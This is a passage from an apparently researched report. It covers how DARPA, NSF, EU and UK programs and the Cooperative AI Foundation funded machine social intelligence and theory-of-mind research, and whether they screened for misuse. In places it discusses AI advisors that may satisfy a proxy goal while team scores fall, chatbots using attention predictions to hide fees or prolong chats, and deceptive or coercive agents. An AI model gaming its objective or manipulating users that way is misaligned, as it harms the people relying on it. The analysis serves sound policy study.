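The University of Southern California (USC) team instead started with a set of complete models of possible players, each with beliefs about the task and the other players. Its agent shifted probability towards the models that best matched what the real player did. Other teams used neural networks, or stories that explained a player's past actions. None of the six descriptions mentions a large language model, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can infer.

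### Advisors that spoke to the team

In Study 3 the agents sent short messages to the players during the mission. Some teams had a human advisor instead, and others had none. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that human advisors did not significantly improve performance in the program's experiments as a whole. This makes the machines' results harder to interpret, because if people did not help either, the cause may have been the game or the method of giving advice more than the machines' social skill.

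Pynadath and colleagues built USC's advisor and gave it no knowledge of the rescue task itself. Other research teams' software supplied it with measures such as players' trust in one another, their anxiety and their progress on joint tasks. The advisor used these to estimate five aspects of teamwork, including coordination and confidence, and then calculated which available message would raise them most. One message congratulated a player who had moved a victim to the treatment area, and another pointed out that a player had ignored a teammate's requests. The researchers set the strengths of the links between measures, teamwork and messages by hand, with what they called "significant guesswork".

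The thirteen teams that worked with this advisor had the lowest mission scores of any group and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. But they scored highest on a measure of collective effort, above even the teams with a human advisor. Pynadath and colleagues note that these teams generally had weaker gaming skills to begin with and that their advisor sent the fewest messages.

They also compared behaviour before and after each kind of message. In 12 of 18 missions, players ignored requests less often after the reminder about them, which the researchers took as a sign of a positive effect. But if the reminder did nothing and each mission's change were a coin toss, a result at least this good would still occur about 12% of the time. The advisor also sent messages only once a problem had become noticeable, and some such problems pass by themselves. Another message, which suggested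 that somebody help a player with many unanswered requests, preceded an improvement in only 2 of 20 missions.

In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (2023), Williams, Bendell and colleagues sorted the messages from all six advisors. About 30% were encouragement. About 14% explicitly attributed a state of mind to someone, such as telling a player that the medic seemed to be treating victims in the order they were found, regardless of severity. Teams that received more of these attributions tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.29, so the number of such messages accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores.

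Williams and colleagues suggest that the messages interfered with the players' own understanding of their teammates, or told them what they already knew. Poor performance may also have led to more messages, since an advisor has more to comment on when a team is in trouble. The share of a team's messages that attributed states of mind had almost no relation to its score, so the evidence against this kind of message is weak. Withholding some of the messages at random would have been a better test.

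The same laboratory reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 2,067 messages separately for each advisor. Teams scored better when Charles River Analytics' agent devoted more of its messages to sharing information, and when SIFT's agent devoted more of its messages to advice about players' roles. Encouragement seemed to go with worse results for half of the agents. The most common encouraging message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", which the researchers thought may have distracted or annoyed people. They warn that their analysis was exploratory and used a loose statistical threshold, so some of these links are probably coincidences. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, another analysis of the advisors, also reports some evidence of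 better performance and some harm from the way the agents advised and motivated people.

### Bomb disposal and the profiling of players

Study 4 opened the program to the public on a large online testbed and gave players a new task. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), an article by researchers at the University of Central Florida, describes how players had to apply coloured tools to each bomb in the right order. Each player could carry at most two of the three colours, so a bomb that needed red, green and blue required at least two people. Once a player applied the first tool, the team had 15 seconds to finish.

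The two advisors were RITA, from Dynamic Object Language Labs and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon University. They observed the players' movements, messages and work on the bombs, pointed out gaps in what the team knew, and suggested ways for players to support one another. Players could answer only by choosing from a list the advisor supplied.

The article found no clear performance gain over what might be expected from all-human teams. DARPA had wanted teams with an agent to recover from disruptions much faster than all-human teams, so the result was disappointing after about four years. Fouse, who worked on the program, told ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had proved "a bit limited".

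The advisors also had limitations that had little to do with inferring what players were thinking. They could not carry information about a player from one mission to the next, so they gave much the same advice to beginners and veterans. Their messages appeared in pop-up boxes while players were trying to defuse bombs.

The Florida researchers had hoped that player profiles would help the machine advisors, which had no time to learn about the strangers they advised. They combined each player's sense of direction and gaming experience into a measure of "taskwork potential". "Teamwork potential" combined attitudes to group work, readiness to take the lead socially, and the score on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. A team counted as high on either scale if most of its members did.

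The profiles predicted what teams thought of themselves and their advisor. Teams that were high on at least one scale had better opinions of both, and teams high on both scales were the most positive. It is less clear that profiling helped anyone give better advice. The 2025 article suggests that high-potential teams gained most from the advisors, particularly from suggestions about dividing the work. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, the Florida team's account of the earlier rescue missions, concludes that low-potential teams gained most. Both findings could be true, since the tasks and advisors differed, but a designer can't tell from them which teams to help or how.

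A team's score affected how its members rated their own teamwork, but it had no significant effect on how they rated the advisor, including its trustworthiness. Members may not have seen the advisor as part of the team, and so given it neither credit nor blame. The statistics probably overstate the precision of these findings, because they treat 1,095 missions as separate cases although only 276 people took part, one of them 131 times.

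### What the experiments can say about exploitation

The main reports on the four studies cover the accuracy of the agents' inferences, the teams' scores and behaviour, and people's opinions. They describe no measure of deception or over-reliance, and no trial in which an agent advised players against their own interests. The size of any harmful effects is therefore unknown, and the helpful effects were small or inconsistent. An asymmetry criterion depends on comparing the two.

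The advisors had no motive to mislead anyone and little information to mislead them with. In Study 3, neither the human nor the machine advisors could see the records of where victims and dangerous rooms were. In Study 4, the advisors knew only what the players had already found in the bomb field, so they could not have hidden a bomb that only they knew about, though they could have misreported one player's actions to another. These limits made the experiment a fair test of teamwork advice, since the machines could not give away the answers. They would be a sensible precaution in a real product too, but the taxi assistant that keeps quiet about a late flight has information that its user lacks.

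Over-reliance means following a machine more than its advice deserves, so measuring it requires some bad advice. The evaluation team planned in 2021 to measure compliance, meaning whether people did what the agent suggested. Compliance alone doesn't measure over-reliance, because high compliance is a problem only if the advice is often wrong. People's ratings of the advisor did not depend on their team's score, which is a warning sign because it suggests that they were not judging the advisor by results. It does not show that anyone made a mistake by following the advice.

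The profiles add to this concern because they identified, from a few tests and questionnaires, the kind of team that would rate an advisor as trustworthy whether or not the team did well. Designers could use this to give sceptical teams better explanations, but it could also help fraudsters choose victims.

USC's advisor comes closest to having a different goal from its team. It was rewarded for better teamwork, as measured by the five variables, but not for the number of victims saved. Its teams made the most effort and had the lowest scores, roughly as one might expect if an agent pursued that reward successfully, though weaker players and a lack of knowledge about the task are likelier causes. In its 2021 slides, DARPA warned more generally that an AI system can satisfy the literal specification of its goal without achieving the intended outcome.

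The testbed could have measured the harm from deceptive advisors and the gain from honest ones on the same scale, as Costello and colleagues did for conspiracy theories. Players would have consented to possible deception, and some advisors would have tried to lower the team's score. Study 4 collected more than a thousand missions on servers that started automatically, so an extra condition need not have been expensive.

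Harming a team may take less skill than helping one. A dishonest advisor only has to send somebody to the wrong room, while an honest one has to notice something that three busy people have missed. The result could therefore have been informative, though it is fair to object that advisors too clumsy to help a team might also have been too clumsy to hurt one.

### What became of the data and the testbed

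The program's data and testbed are easier to trace than its agents. Arizona State University published the Study 3 data, and the public dataset for Study 4 includes the files needed to run the testbed. The Study 4 dataset records players' actions every few hundred milliseconds, along with the messages between advisors and teams. Outside researchers could use it to check how often people followed advice and whether doing so helped them. The Pentagon owned the original testbed, and by July 2021 DARPA had adapted it for use in other programs. DARPA's slides do not name those programs.

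Two of the six teams that had built agents for the rescue missions, MIT's and Carnegie Mellon's, went on to build the advisors for Study 4. DARPA expected artificial social intelligence to matter well beyond either game. The same slides call it "a critical building block to achieve AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This gave the agency a stronger reason to ask how else someone might use the research.

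### Kallisti: modelling an adversary's mind

In December 2024, a few months after ASIST ended, DARPA announced plans for a program to help national security decision-makers choose strategies for "deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries". The notice, DARPA's *Theory of Mind*, proposed an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model what an adversary knows and predict what the adversary will do. The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025) reported in January that DARPA had renamed the program Kallisti. DARPA's (2025) formal solicitation, issued under that name in February, confirms the link by describing the aim in nearly the same words. Proposals were due on 4 April 2025.

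According to the solicitation, the model should cover what the adversary believes about its surroundings, what risks and rewards it sees, and what strategies it uses to reach the outcome it wants. Algorithms and human experts would then explore possible courses of action together in simulations. DARPA expected this to support deterrence (discouraging an adversary from acting) and compellence (pressuring it into acting). The Sociable's article describes the purpose as to "predict and manipulate" adversaries. "Manipulate" is the article's word, although compellence does mean changing what an adversary does.

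ASIST and Kallisti both call for a machine that estimates what somebody believes and predicts what they will do next. An ASIST agent was supposed to use this to help that person succeed, whereas a Kallisti model would help its users get what they want from that person.

Inferring an adversary's beliefs is also harder. Freeman and colleagues could score an agent's guess about a player's key because they had handed out the keys, but nobody can check a guess about a foreign commander's beliefs that way, except perhaps years later. Teammates also had good reason to make their intentions obvious, while an adversary who knows that a model is watching has reason to mislead it. In the numbered-blocks example, the searcher's going through two marked doors raised the probability of a swapped key from 33% to 89%. If the searcher were an adversary trying to look confused, the same behaviour might not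 be evidence of a swapped key.

Modelling an adversary can make both sides safer. If a country mistakes its neighbour's naval exercise for the start of an invasion, the neighbour could use a model to detect the mistake, then announce the exercise's route and end date. Deterrence can also work through true beliefs, when a country shows that it could repel an attack. But a country could use the same model to find the bluff its adversary is most likely to fall for. In the public description, the task is to make the prediction, and whoever receives it decides whether to use it honestly.

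That description states no preference for uses that would benefit both sides. It also doesn't fully describe the selection, because applicants had to request part of the solicitation as Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not secret but is not freely released by the government. Outsiders could read the ASIST criteria and see that DARPA had not asked reviewers about misuse, but they cannot tell from Kallisti's public description whether DARPA asked applicants how a wrong prediction might start the conflict that the program is meant to deter.

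## Public science programs and university funds, 2018–2026

In 2019, DARPA set out to fund the development of social skills in machines. Public science agencies more often announce a broad subject and choose among the proposals they receive, so they funded machine social intelligence under the headings of AI safety, mental health, machine awareness and doctoral training. The heading affected what researchers did with the money and whether anyone had to consider harmful uses before researchers received it.

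### NSF's safety program

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with parts that learn from data. It planned to spend $20 million in two annual rounds, each supporting up to five projects of up to $800,000 and up to four of up to $1.5 million (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the program, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

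NSF's partners could watch the review and read the proposals and the anonymised reviews, but NSF chose the winners. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal. Whatever its own criteria were, Open Philanthropy could influence the choice mainly through the subject it had agreed to support.

Reviewers applied NSF's two standing criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. For both, NSF told them to consider "what benefits could accrue if the project is successful", but it did not ask a matching question about harm. A reviewer who followed that instruction exactly would prefer proposal A in the worked example above, which adds the most cooperative skill and also the most exploitative skill. Reviewers could still raise harms themselves.

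NSF added four criteria for this program, and it returned without review any proposal that lacked a section on one of them. Suppose a team wants to build software that judges whether a patient has understood how to take a medicine. It would have to cover:

1. Components: which parts of the software learn from data, and why they suit the job.
2. Rationale: what "safe" means here, in plain language but precisely. For example, the software wrongly reports that a patient has understood in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.
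3. Safety plan: the conditions under which this holds, such as patients speaking a language the software knows, and a method for checking how far it holds.
4. Validation: tests of whether the method works. For the larger grants, these had to include experiments on an actual system.

The NSF rule that matters most for social skill excluded proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. If the medicine software mistakes confusion for understanding in one conversation in ten, a team could halve the errors by training it on more conversations. Patients would be safer, but NSF would probably have ruled the project out of scope because the gain would come from ordinary accuracy. A team that proposed teaching the software to recognise when it was unsure and to call a nurse would have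 had a much better chance.

NSF's rule was closer to an asymmetry criterion than any other rule published by the programs in this section. Better general performance helps every use of a system, good or bad, and companies already have strong reasons to pay for it. But NSF was separating safety from ordinary performance, not helpful uses from harmful ones. Software that can detect when it has misread somebody would also be useful to a fraudster, who could wait until it showed high confidence that the victim believed the story.

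NSF's idea of safety covered some social failures. It listed reporting unjustified confidence and "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers had to prevent. The second would include an advisor that raised a team's effort while the team's score fell, as USC's may have done in the ASIST experiments. It would not include an assistant that does what its developer intends, such as a taxi assistant that keeps quiet about a late flight because the company wants it to. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a project on outsiders who trick an assistant into misleading its user would have had trouble qualifying too.

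NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, counted 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The subjects it listed include safety-aware learning algorithms and several approaches to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. None of the listed subjects involves inferring what people believe or want, so NSF's strictest rule about what counted as safety seems to have applied to little research on machine social intelligence.

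### A mental-health institute at Brown University

NSF did fund research on social skill two years later. In July 2025, as part of a $100 million round of AI institutes, it announced the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA). According to Brown University (2025), which leads ARIA, the $20 million effort aims to develop assistants capable of "trustworthy, sensitive and context-aware interactions with people", with mental and behavioural health as the motivating use. NSF had planned the same amount for its entire safety program. The grant runs from October 2025 to September 2030, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a participating research centre at Dartmouth College.

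Inferring mental states is central to the plan for a national center on AI and mental health. Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025) describes assistants that can interpret a person's "unique behavioral needs", and devices and wearable sensors that would offer personalised assessment and intervention. Such an assistant might infer that a man is struggling because he has stopped sleeping and answering his friends, even though he says he is fine. The participants also plan to study human and machine cognition together because they think successful interaction depends on both.

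Ellie Pavlick, the Brown computer scientist who directs ARIA, told The Brown Daily Herald (2025) that the institute chose mental health because it represents many of the "really big, really hard problems that current AI can't handle". She added that news stories about chatbots damaging their users' mental health had made it more urgent to ask what people want from AI. She gave these reasons after the award. NSF's reviewers may have shared them, but the public announcements describe the institute's planned work and do not include the reviews.

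A mental-health assistant is more revealing to study than a rescue game because the person using it wants to feel better, while the company that runs it may earn more the longer that person keeps talking. An assistant that detects loneliness could suggest phoning a sister, or it could ask another question to prolong the chat. Measuring how often it did each would provide the comparison that ASIST lacked. ARIA began only in October 2025, so it is too early to say whether its researchers will make that comparison.

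NSF chose a team that includes people likely to ask about harm. The University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute focused on intuitive, trustworthy AI* (2025) lists Data and Society, a civil society organisation in New York, among the members, and names a law professor as one of the two leaders of the university's contribution. Critics inside a project can change its design over five years, while reviewers assess it only briefly. But those critics depend on the project for funding and cannot deny it the award.

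### "Awareness Inside"

In June 2021 the European Innovation Council, the EU body that supports risky early-stage technology, took a different approach to social skill by inviting researchers to build machines with awareness. Its *EIC Pathfinder challenge* required proposals to offer new concepts of awareness that apply beyond humans, to demonstrate what awareness adds to a technology, and to define an approach to engineering it, including its ethical limits. Suggested uses included safer robots, decision support for surgeons, and chatbots.

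As part of its reasoning, the Council cited the argument that people will accept robots or chatbots as trustworthy partners only if they can attribute some awareness and understanding to them. Della Santina and other researchers on the funded projects concluded from this that systems that *appear* aware could help gain human trust. But a chatbot may say "I can see this is hard for you" because it has understood the problem, or because it has learned that people stay longer when they read that sentence.

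#### How the evaluators scored proposals

The European Commission's *Evaluation Form (HE EIC Pathfinder Challenges)* (2021) had evaluators mark each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria:

- Excellence, with 60% of the weight and a pass mark of 4. It covered relevance to the challenge, novelty and the plausibility of the method.
- Impact, with 20% and a pass mark of 3. It covered economic and social effects, the protection and commercial use of results, and public communication.
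- Quality of implementation, with 20% and a pass mark of 3. It covered the team, the work plan and the use of resources.

The weights mattered only for ranking the proposals that passed. In an invented example, a project to build a chatbot that predicts its users' intentions gets 4.5 for excellence, 3.5 for impact and 4 for implementation, so its score is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.2. A project to detect when chatbots exploit such predictions gets 4, 5 and 4, which also comes to 4.2. Half a point of excellence was worth as much as a point and a half of impact. An evaluator who thought a project socially valuable could do little to help it unless the science was also very good, and one who thought a project dangerous could do little to stop it except mark its impact below 3.

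According to Engineers Ireland, the Council chose 39 of 403 eligible proposals across five challenges, one of them on awareness, and its programme managers helped select portfolios from among the best applications. The marks were therefore not the only influence on the outcome, and a manager could in principle have balanced a project on predicting people with one on protecting them.

#### What the EU did about deception and manipulation

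The Commission had evaluators answer several questions separately from the scores. One was whether a proposal complied with the principle of "do no significant harm", which in EU funding refers to environmental damage rather than misuse. Another was whether the project had an exclusively civil purpose, because the program could not support military work. This requirement would have ruled out a project like Kallisti, DARPA's program for modelling adversaries, but not a shop's chatbot that made the same inferences about customers.

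The form had one question about AI. If a proposal involved AI, evaluators had to consider the system's technical robustness under the appropriate criterion. Robustness means that a system works reliably, so a chatbot that manipulates people can still be robust.

The Council required proposals to comply with the EU's Trustworthy AI principles. Under these principles, which an expert group set out in guidelines for the Commission in 2019, AI should not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate people. Applicants for EU research money also complete an ethics self-assessment, in which they may have to declare covert or deceptive AI. Ethics experts then review proposals that are already in line for funding. They can attach conditions and, in serious cases, stop a grant.

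The scientific evaluators determined which projects ranked highest, but the Commission told them to judge each proposal as submitted and not to recommend changes. They could not, for example, make funding conditional on the team keeping the model on its own servers. The ethics experts could set such conditions and occasionally remove a project, but they did not score proposals, so they could not move a protective project above a risky one or favor research that would do more for beneficial uses.

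#### The projects

The European Innovation Council supported eight projects under the challenge. The awards listed in its *EIC Pathfinder Challenges* add up to about €29.4 million. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes the projects, at least four of which involve inferring something about the minds of others.

| Project | EU contribution | What the system is meant to infer |
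|---|---|---|
| ASTOUND | €3.3 million | Where a person's attention will go next, as a clue to goals and intentions |
| SymAware | €4.0 million | What nearby people and machines intend, from their messages and actions |
| CAVAA | €4.0 million | Things it cannot observe directly, including other agents' internal states |
| SYMBIOTIK | €4.0 million | The emotions of a person making decisions from a display of data |

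Together these four received €15.3 million, just over half the total. Another project, SUSTAIN, aims to create a building that responds to daily sentiment. EMERGE works on groups of simple robots that pursue shared goals without a common language, so the robots have little reason to mislead one another. METATOOL is about robots that invent tools, and VALAWAI is about AI that takes account of values.

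The settings differ in how much room they leave for exploitation. SymAware's test cases are drones in city airspace and self-driving vehicles, where everyone wants to avoid a crash even if they disagree about who goes first. One of CAVAA's test cases is a health coach, which would have more influence over a single person. SYMBIOTIK's researchers acknowledged the double use in their account of awareness, noting that people in groups have always had to "predict, understand, and manipulate the behavior of others". They proposed basing the machine's social functions on an altruistic environment of several agents. The aim is sensible, but an agent that is generous among other generous agents may behave differently towards a customer.

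#### ASTOUND's attentive chatbot

ASTOUND is the clearest case of a grant for machine social intelligence among the eight. It relies on attention schema theory, the idea of the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano that subjective awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. If a brain can build such a model of itself, it can build one of somebody else, and the project's researchers want a chatbot to do both. In outline:

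1. A language model already gives more weight to some words in a conversation than to others.
2. An added module, the attention schema, builds a simplified description of where that focus is and predicts where it will move.
3. The system makes the same kind of prediction about the person it is talking to.
4. It uses these predictions, with a long-term memory, to choose its reply.

*Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, a progress report in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists banking, retail, healthcare and education among the project's expected markets. The project's researchers suggest personal AI therapists as one benefit. If a customer asking about a loan keeps returning to the monthly payment, a bank's chatbot that tracks her attention could infer that she hasn't noticed the arrangement fee and mention it, or infer that she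 won't notice it and leave it in the small print.

According to its stated objective on CORDIS, the project expects the attention schema to produce "empathic and trustworthy" decisions. That does not follow from the mechanism, since knowing where somebody is looking can be used to harm them as well as help them. The project included some protective work. A team in Paris was to find and remove biases that the chatbot had picked up from its training data, and Della Santina and colleagues report efforts to comply with the EU's AI Act, which bans some seriously harmful forms of manipulation. None of this required anyone to measure whether better predictions of attention made manipulation easier.

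By November 2023, the end of its first year, ASTOUND had few measurable results. The company responsible for the attention schema called its experiments promising but said they needed more work before moving on to complex problems or conversation. ChatGPT's release had also led the researchers to shift some of their effort to problems such as memory and moral values in large language models.

### A doctoral centre at Glasgow

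In February 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's public research funder, announced 16 centres for doctoral training in AI, which would share £200 million and train 1,000 PhD students. The national programme's aims were to improve healthcare, tackle climate change and create commercial opportunities. One of the centres was the Centre for Doctoral Training in Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents, known as SOCIAL, led by Alessandro Vinciarelli at the University of Glasgow. The university's *UKRI CDT AI Award* puts SOCIAL's grant at £4.9 million for 50 students, or about £98,000 each.

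A grant of this kind moves the important choices away from the funder. UKRI picked a centre, which then had to find 50 thesis topics over several years. A national reviewer could ask whether social intelligence in general was worth teaching, but could not examine the topics, because most did not exist yet. The centre worked with 16 industrial partners, and SOCIAL CDT's *Project Writing Event 2019* (2019) names Microsoft, Dyson, Telefonica and Rakuten among them. Such partners know which problems occur in real products, but they also have commercial reasons to prefer some topics.

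Two of the projects that the centre advertised directly concern mental states. SINAPSE (2022), a Scottish medical imaging network, listed a project for 2020 entry that aimed to improve cognitive training by predicting people's enjoyment, anxiety and arousal during it from their performance, brain signals and eye movements. A training program that detects rising anxiety can make the next exercise easier, though a gambling app could use the same signal to time an offer. FindAPhD's *Digital user representations and perspective taking in mediated communication* advertised a project on how people take one another's perspective when they communicate through technology. The advertisements show what the supervisors wanted to study, whether or not students took up the projects.

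UKRI's announcement and the centre's advertisements contain no preference for cooperative uses and no question about misuse. The university's ethics committees would presumably have reviewed experiments on people, but as with DARPA, that review protects the study's volunteers and not people who later encounter the finished product, such as gamblers.

### The five tests applied

| Program | Relative effect | Neglectedness | Harm screen | Limits on recipients | Limits on publication |
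|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Partly: safety gains had to go beyond better general performance | No | Only for failures of the system itself | None found | None found; NSF posts a public summary of each project's outcomes |
| NSF, ARIA | No published rule, though the subject is a sensitive one | No published rule | Standard NSF criteria, which ask about benefits | None announced | None announced |
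| EU, Awareness Inside | No | Partly: evaluators scored novelty | Yes, through compliance rules and ethics review | No military purposes, but otherwise few limits | None found; evaluators scored plans for open science |
| UK, SOCIAL | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule on misuse | None announced | None announced |

A funder may have had a selection rule that it did not publish. Reviewers worked from NSF's safety solicitation and the EU's evaluation form, but the public record for ARIA and SOCIAL consists largely of announcements that universities wrote to celebrate awards.

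An agency can reasonably defend leaving such questions out. If it supports thousands of projects, it needs criteria that a chemist and a linguist can both use. Reviewers who have to guess how basic research will be misused will often guess wrongly, as the Soviet censors did with radar. They also tend to know far more about whether an experiment will work than about how a bank will use the results. But NSF's exclusion of ordinary performance gains shows that an agency can write a rule about relative effects for a single program without changing its general criteria. That rule also asked reviewers to judge whether a gain in safety came from a safety method or merely from higher accuracy, a technical question they were qualified to answer.

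### Who paid for tests of theory of mind

The programs above provided some of the money for tests of whether language models have theory of mind at all. During ASTOUND's first year, a team at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf gave the same theory-of-mind tests to language models and a large number of people to learn how to evaluate consciousness in humans and chatbots. On the project's blog, fjmirandav (2024) credits the resulting study to members of the ASTOUND consortium and cites the EU grant.

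That study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared two GPT models and Meta's open model LLaMA2 with human participants. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, unintended insults, and "strange stories" in which a character lies, misleads or manipulates. The researchers wrote new items for every test except irony, in case the models had seen the published ones in training.

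Scores on the test of unintended insults can mislead. In one story, a man called Richard says something hurtful about a toy aeroplane because he has forgotten that James gave it to him. The model has to say whether Richard remembered. The GPT models did badly on this test, while LLaMA2 did better than the humans. But the correct answer to this question was "no" in all 15 stories, so a program that always answered "no" would have got full marks without understanding anything.

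The researchers therefore asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, and wrote three versions of each new story. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion and makes fun of an awkward boy who wrote poetry, not realising that it was him. In another, she asks where the bar is, which reveals nothing about what she remembers. In the last, she asks whether he still writes poetry, so she evidently remembers. At least 50 people answered each item, 900 in all.

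LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, possibly because it tended to assume that people were ignorant. The GPT models could work out what the speaker probably knew but were too cautious to commit to an answer. This matters to anyone using such scores to judge risk, because a model can score low despite being able to make the inference, and developers can train away its caution. The strange stories have a related limit, since they test whether a model can explain a lie, not whether it would tell one.

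Other studies of this kind had quite different backers.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Who paid, as far as is known | Purpose of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* | False beliefs, irony, hints, insults and lies | European Innovation Council, through ASTOUND | To build and evaluate a chatbot with artificial consciousness |
| Siy and colleagues | Nested beliefs | Probably Google, at least in part | Not stated |
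| *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* | Behaviour in bargaining games | Singapore's National Medical Research Council | Medical research |

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Siy, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), in the middle row, tested five models on statements such as "I think that you believe that she knows" and found that the best performed at about the level of adult humans. Google lists the paper on its research site, which suggests that the company supported the work, though other funders may have too.

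These three studies are too few to show who funds most of this research, and they are not a random sample. Even three studies chosen at random would miss a funder behind half of all such work one time in eight. The three do show that a test of theory of mind can be funded from a budget for something else, including consciousness and medicine. A paper's acknowledgement identifies the budget, but only the call for proposals can show what the funder wanted to support. ASTOUND's call sought a machine with awareness, and the Hamburg tests were one partner's task within the €3.3 million project.

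## Cooperative AI and the idea of differential progress, 2020–2023

None of the agencies described so far had a rule that favoured helpful uses of social skill over harmful ones, although NSF's refusal to pay for ordinary performance gains came close. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, published such a preference around 2022. It grew out of a December 2020 paper in which eight researchers, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a new research field and listed the ways it could do harm.

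In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues defined the field as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They expected much of the work to use settings where agents share a goal, as DARPA's rescue games did, but argued that researchers also needed mixed-motive settings, where agents have reasons to distrust and deceive one another.

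### Four kinds of skill and their other uses

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the skills needed for cooperation into four groups and illustrated them with self-driving cars. They also described how each could aid coercion, which they defined as getting something from someone through threats or force.

| Family | Cooperative use on the road | Coercive use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Working out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car | Finding a target's weaknesses |
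| Communication | Telling other cars that it is blocking the way because it is waiting for a space | Making a dishonest message seem honest |
| Commitment | Promising to keep moving across the lanes, so that another driver lets it in | Making a threat believable |
| Institutions | Setting road charges that reduce congestion for everyone | Promoting obedience, or bending rules to serve a few |

Commitment is the clearest example of this double use. Suppose two factories share a river. Each saves money by dumping its waste there, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither dumped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one factory can bind itself to keep its waste out of the river for exactly as long as the other does, the other has a reason to stop dumping too. But the same ability would also let it credibly threaten to poison the river unless its neighbour pays.

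### Why more cooperation could do harm

Dafoe and colleagues named three downsides, including coercion. Another is that cooperation can harm the people it excludes. Reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals trust one another, and bidders who cooperate in an auction can reduce what the seller receives. Some economists and lawyers think pricing algorithms may make it easier for companies to collude without communicating. A harm screen limited to deception would miss this problem, because the members of a price-fixing ring can be honest with one another.

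Training an agent to cooperate may also teach it coercive skills. An agent that negotiates with strangers has to learn to send messages that others accept as honest and to recognise when others are lying, and both skills would also be useful for deceiving people or other agents.

Cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. People keep contracts partly because they face penalties for breaking them, and competition between groups has plausibly driven the great advances in cooperation, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states. Dafoe and colleagues therefore thought that strong competition between groups might be a good way to teach AI agents to cooperate. If so, it would be hard to teach them to cooperate without also teaching them to compete and coerce.

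They nevertheless proposed, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argued that cooperation helps the cooperators directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that is often smaller. They also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If a buyer and a seller both get better at bluffing and at spotting bluffs, the price may hardly change, but if both get better at finding terms that suit them, both gain. Finally, they noted that large cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic or rival ones.

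The cancelling argument depends on both sides having the skill. A bank's chatbot that tracks a customer's attention has an advantage over a customer with no comparable assistant, and nothing cancels it. The hypothesis covers only widely shared gains, so a funder who relied on it would have to consider who ends up with the skill. Dafoe and colleagues extended the argument to destructive weapons, which they said often cancel through deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. But a few decades without nuclear war are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a century. The historical argument suggests that large cooperative groups tend to win, but some of them won by conquest, and the argument leaves out what the conquered lost.

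Their most useful question for a funder was whether some skills help cooperation much more than coercion. They suggested several candidates:

- Cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. An agent can ignore the messages if listening does not pay.
- Mediators that both sides trust, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can verify what a machine observed.
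- Commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts, as opposed to commitments that one party makes alone.

The reason for the last suggestion is that a contract needs the other side's consent, while a threat does not. The other side can refuse a contract that would make it worse off. This protection is incomplete, because someone can use a threat to get a signature, and two companies can sign a contract to overcharge their customers. The case for cheap talk is weaker for people than for game-playing programs, because a person misled by a chatbot may not realize that listening no longer benefits them.

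General skill at understanding others is not among the candidates, and Dafoe and colleagues listed it as useful for coercion.

### The foundation and its $15 million

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to the paper's page at GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked. The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, then a new nonprofit that aimed to improve the lives of future generations. The nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's page *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

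The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that tries to prevent futures containing vast amounts of suffering, advised the donor. Its interest in cooperation comes from its research on how conflicts between AI systems could lead to such futures. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the group says that its recommendations were part of the basis for the $15 million commitment and for a $3 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI. Three of its staff then formed the team that set up the new charity.

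In the same review, the group said it was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but acknowledged that it had failed to investigate causes systematically and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. The decision to fund cooperative AI may still have been a good one, but the review describes no comparison between cooperative AI and other ways of making socially skilled machines safer.

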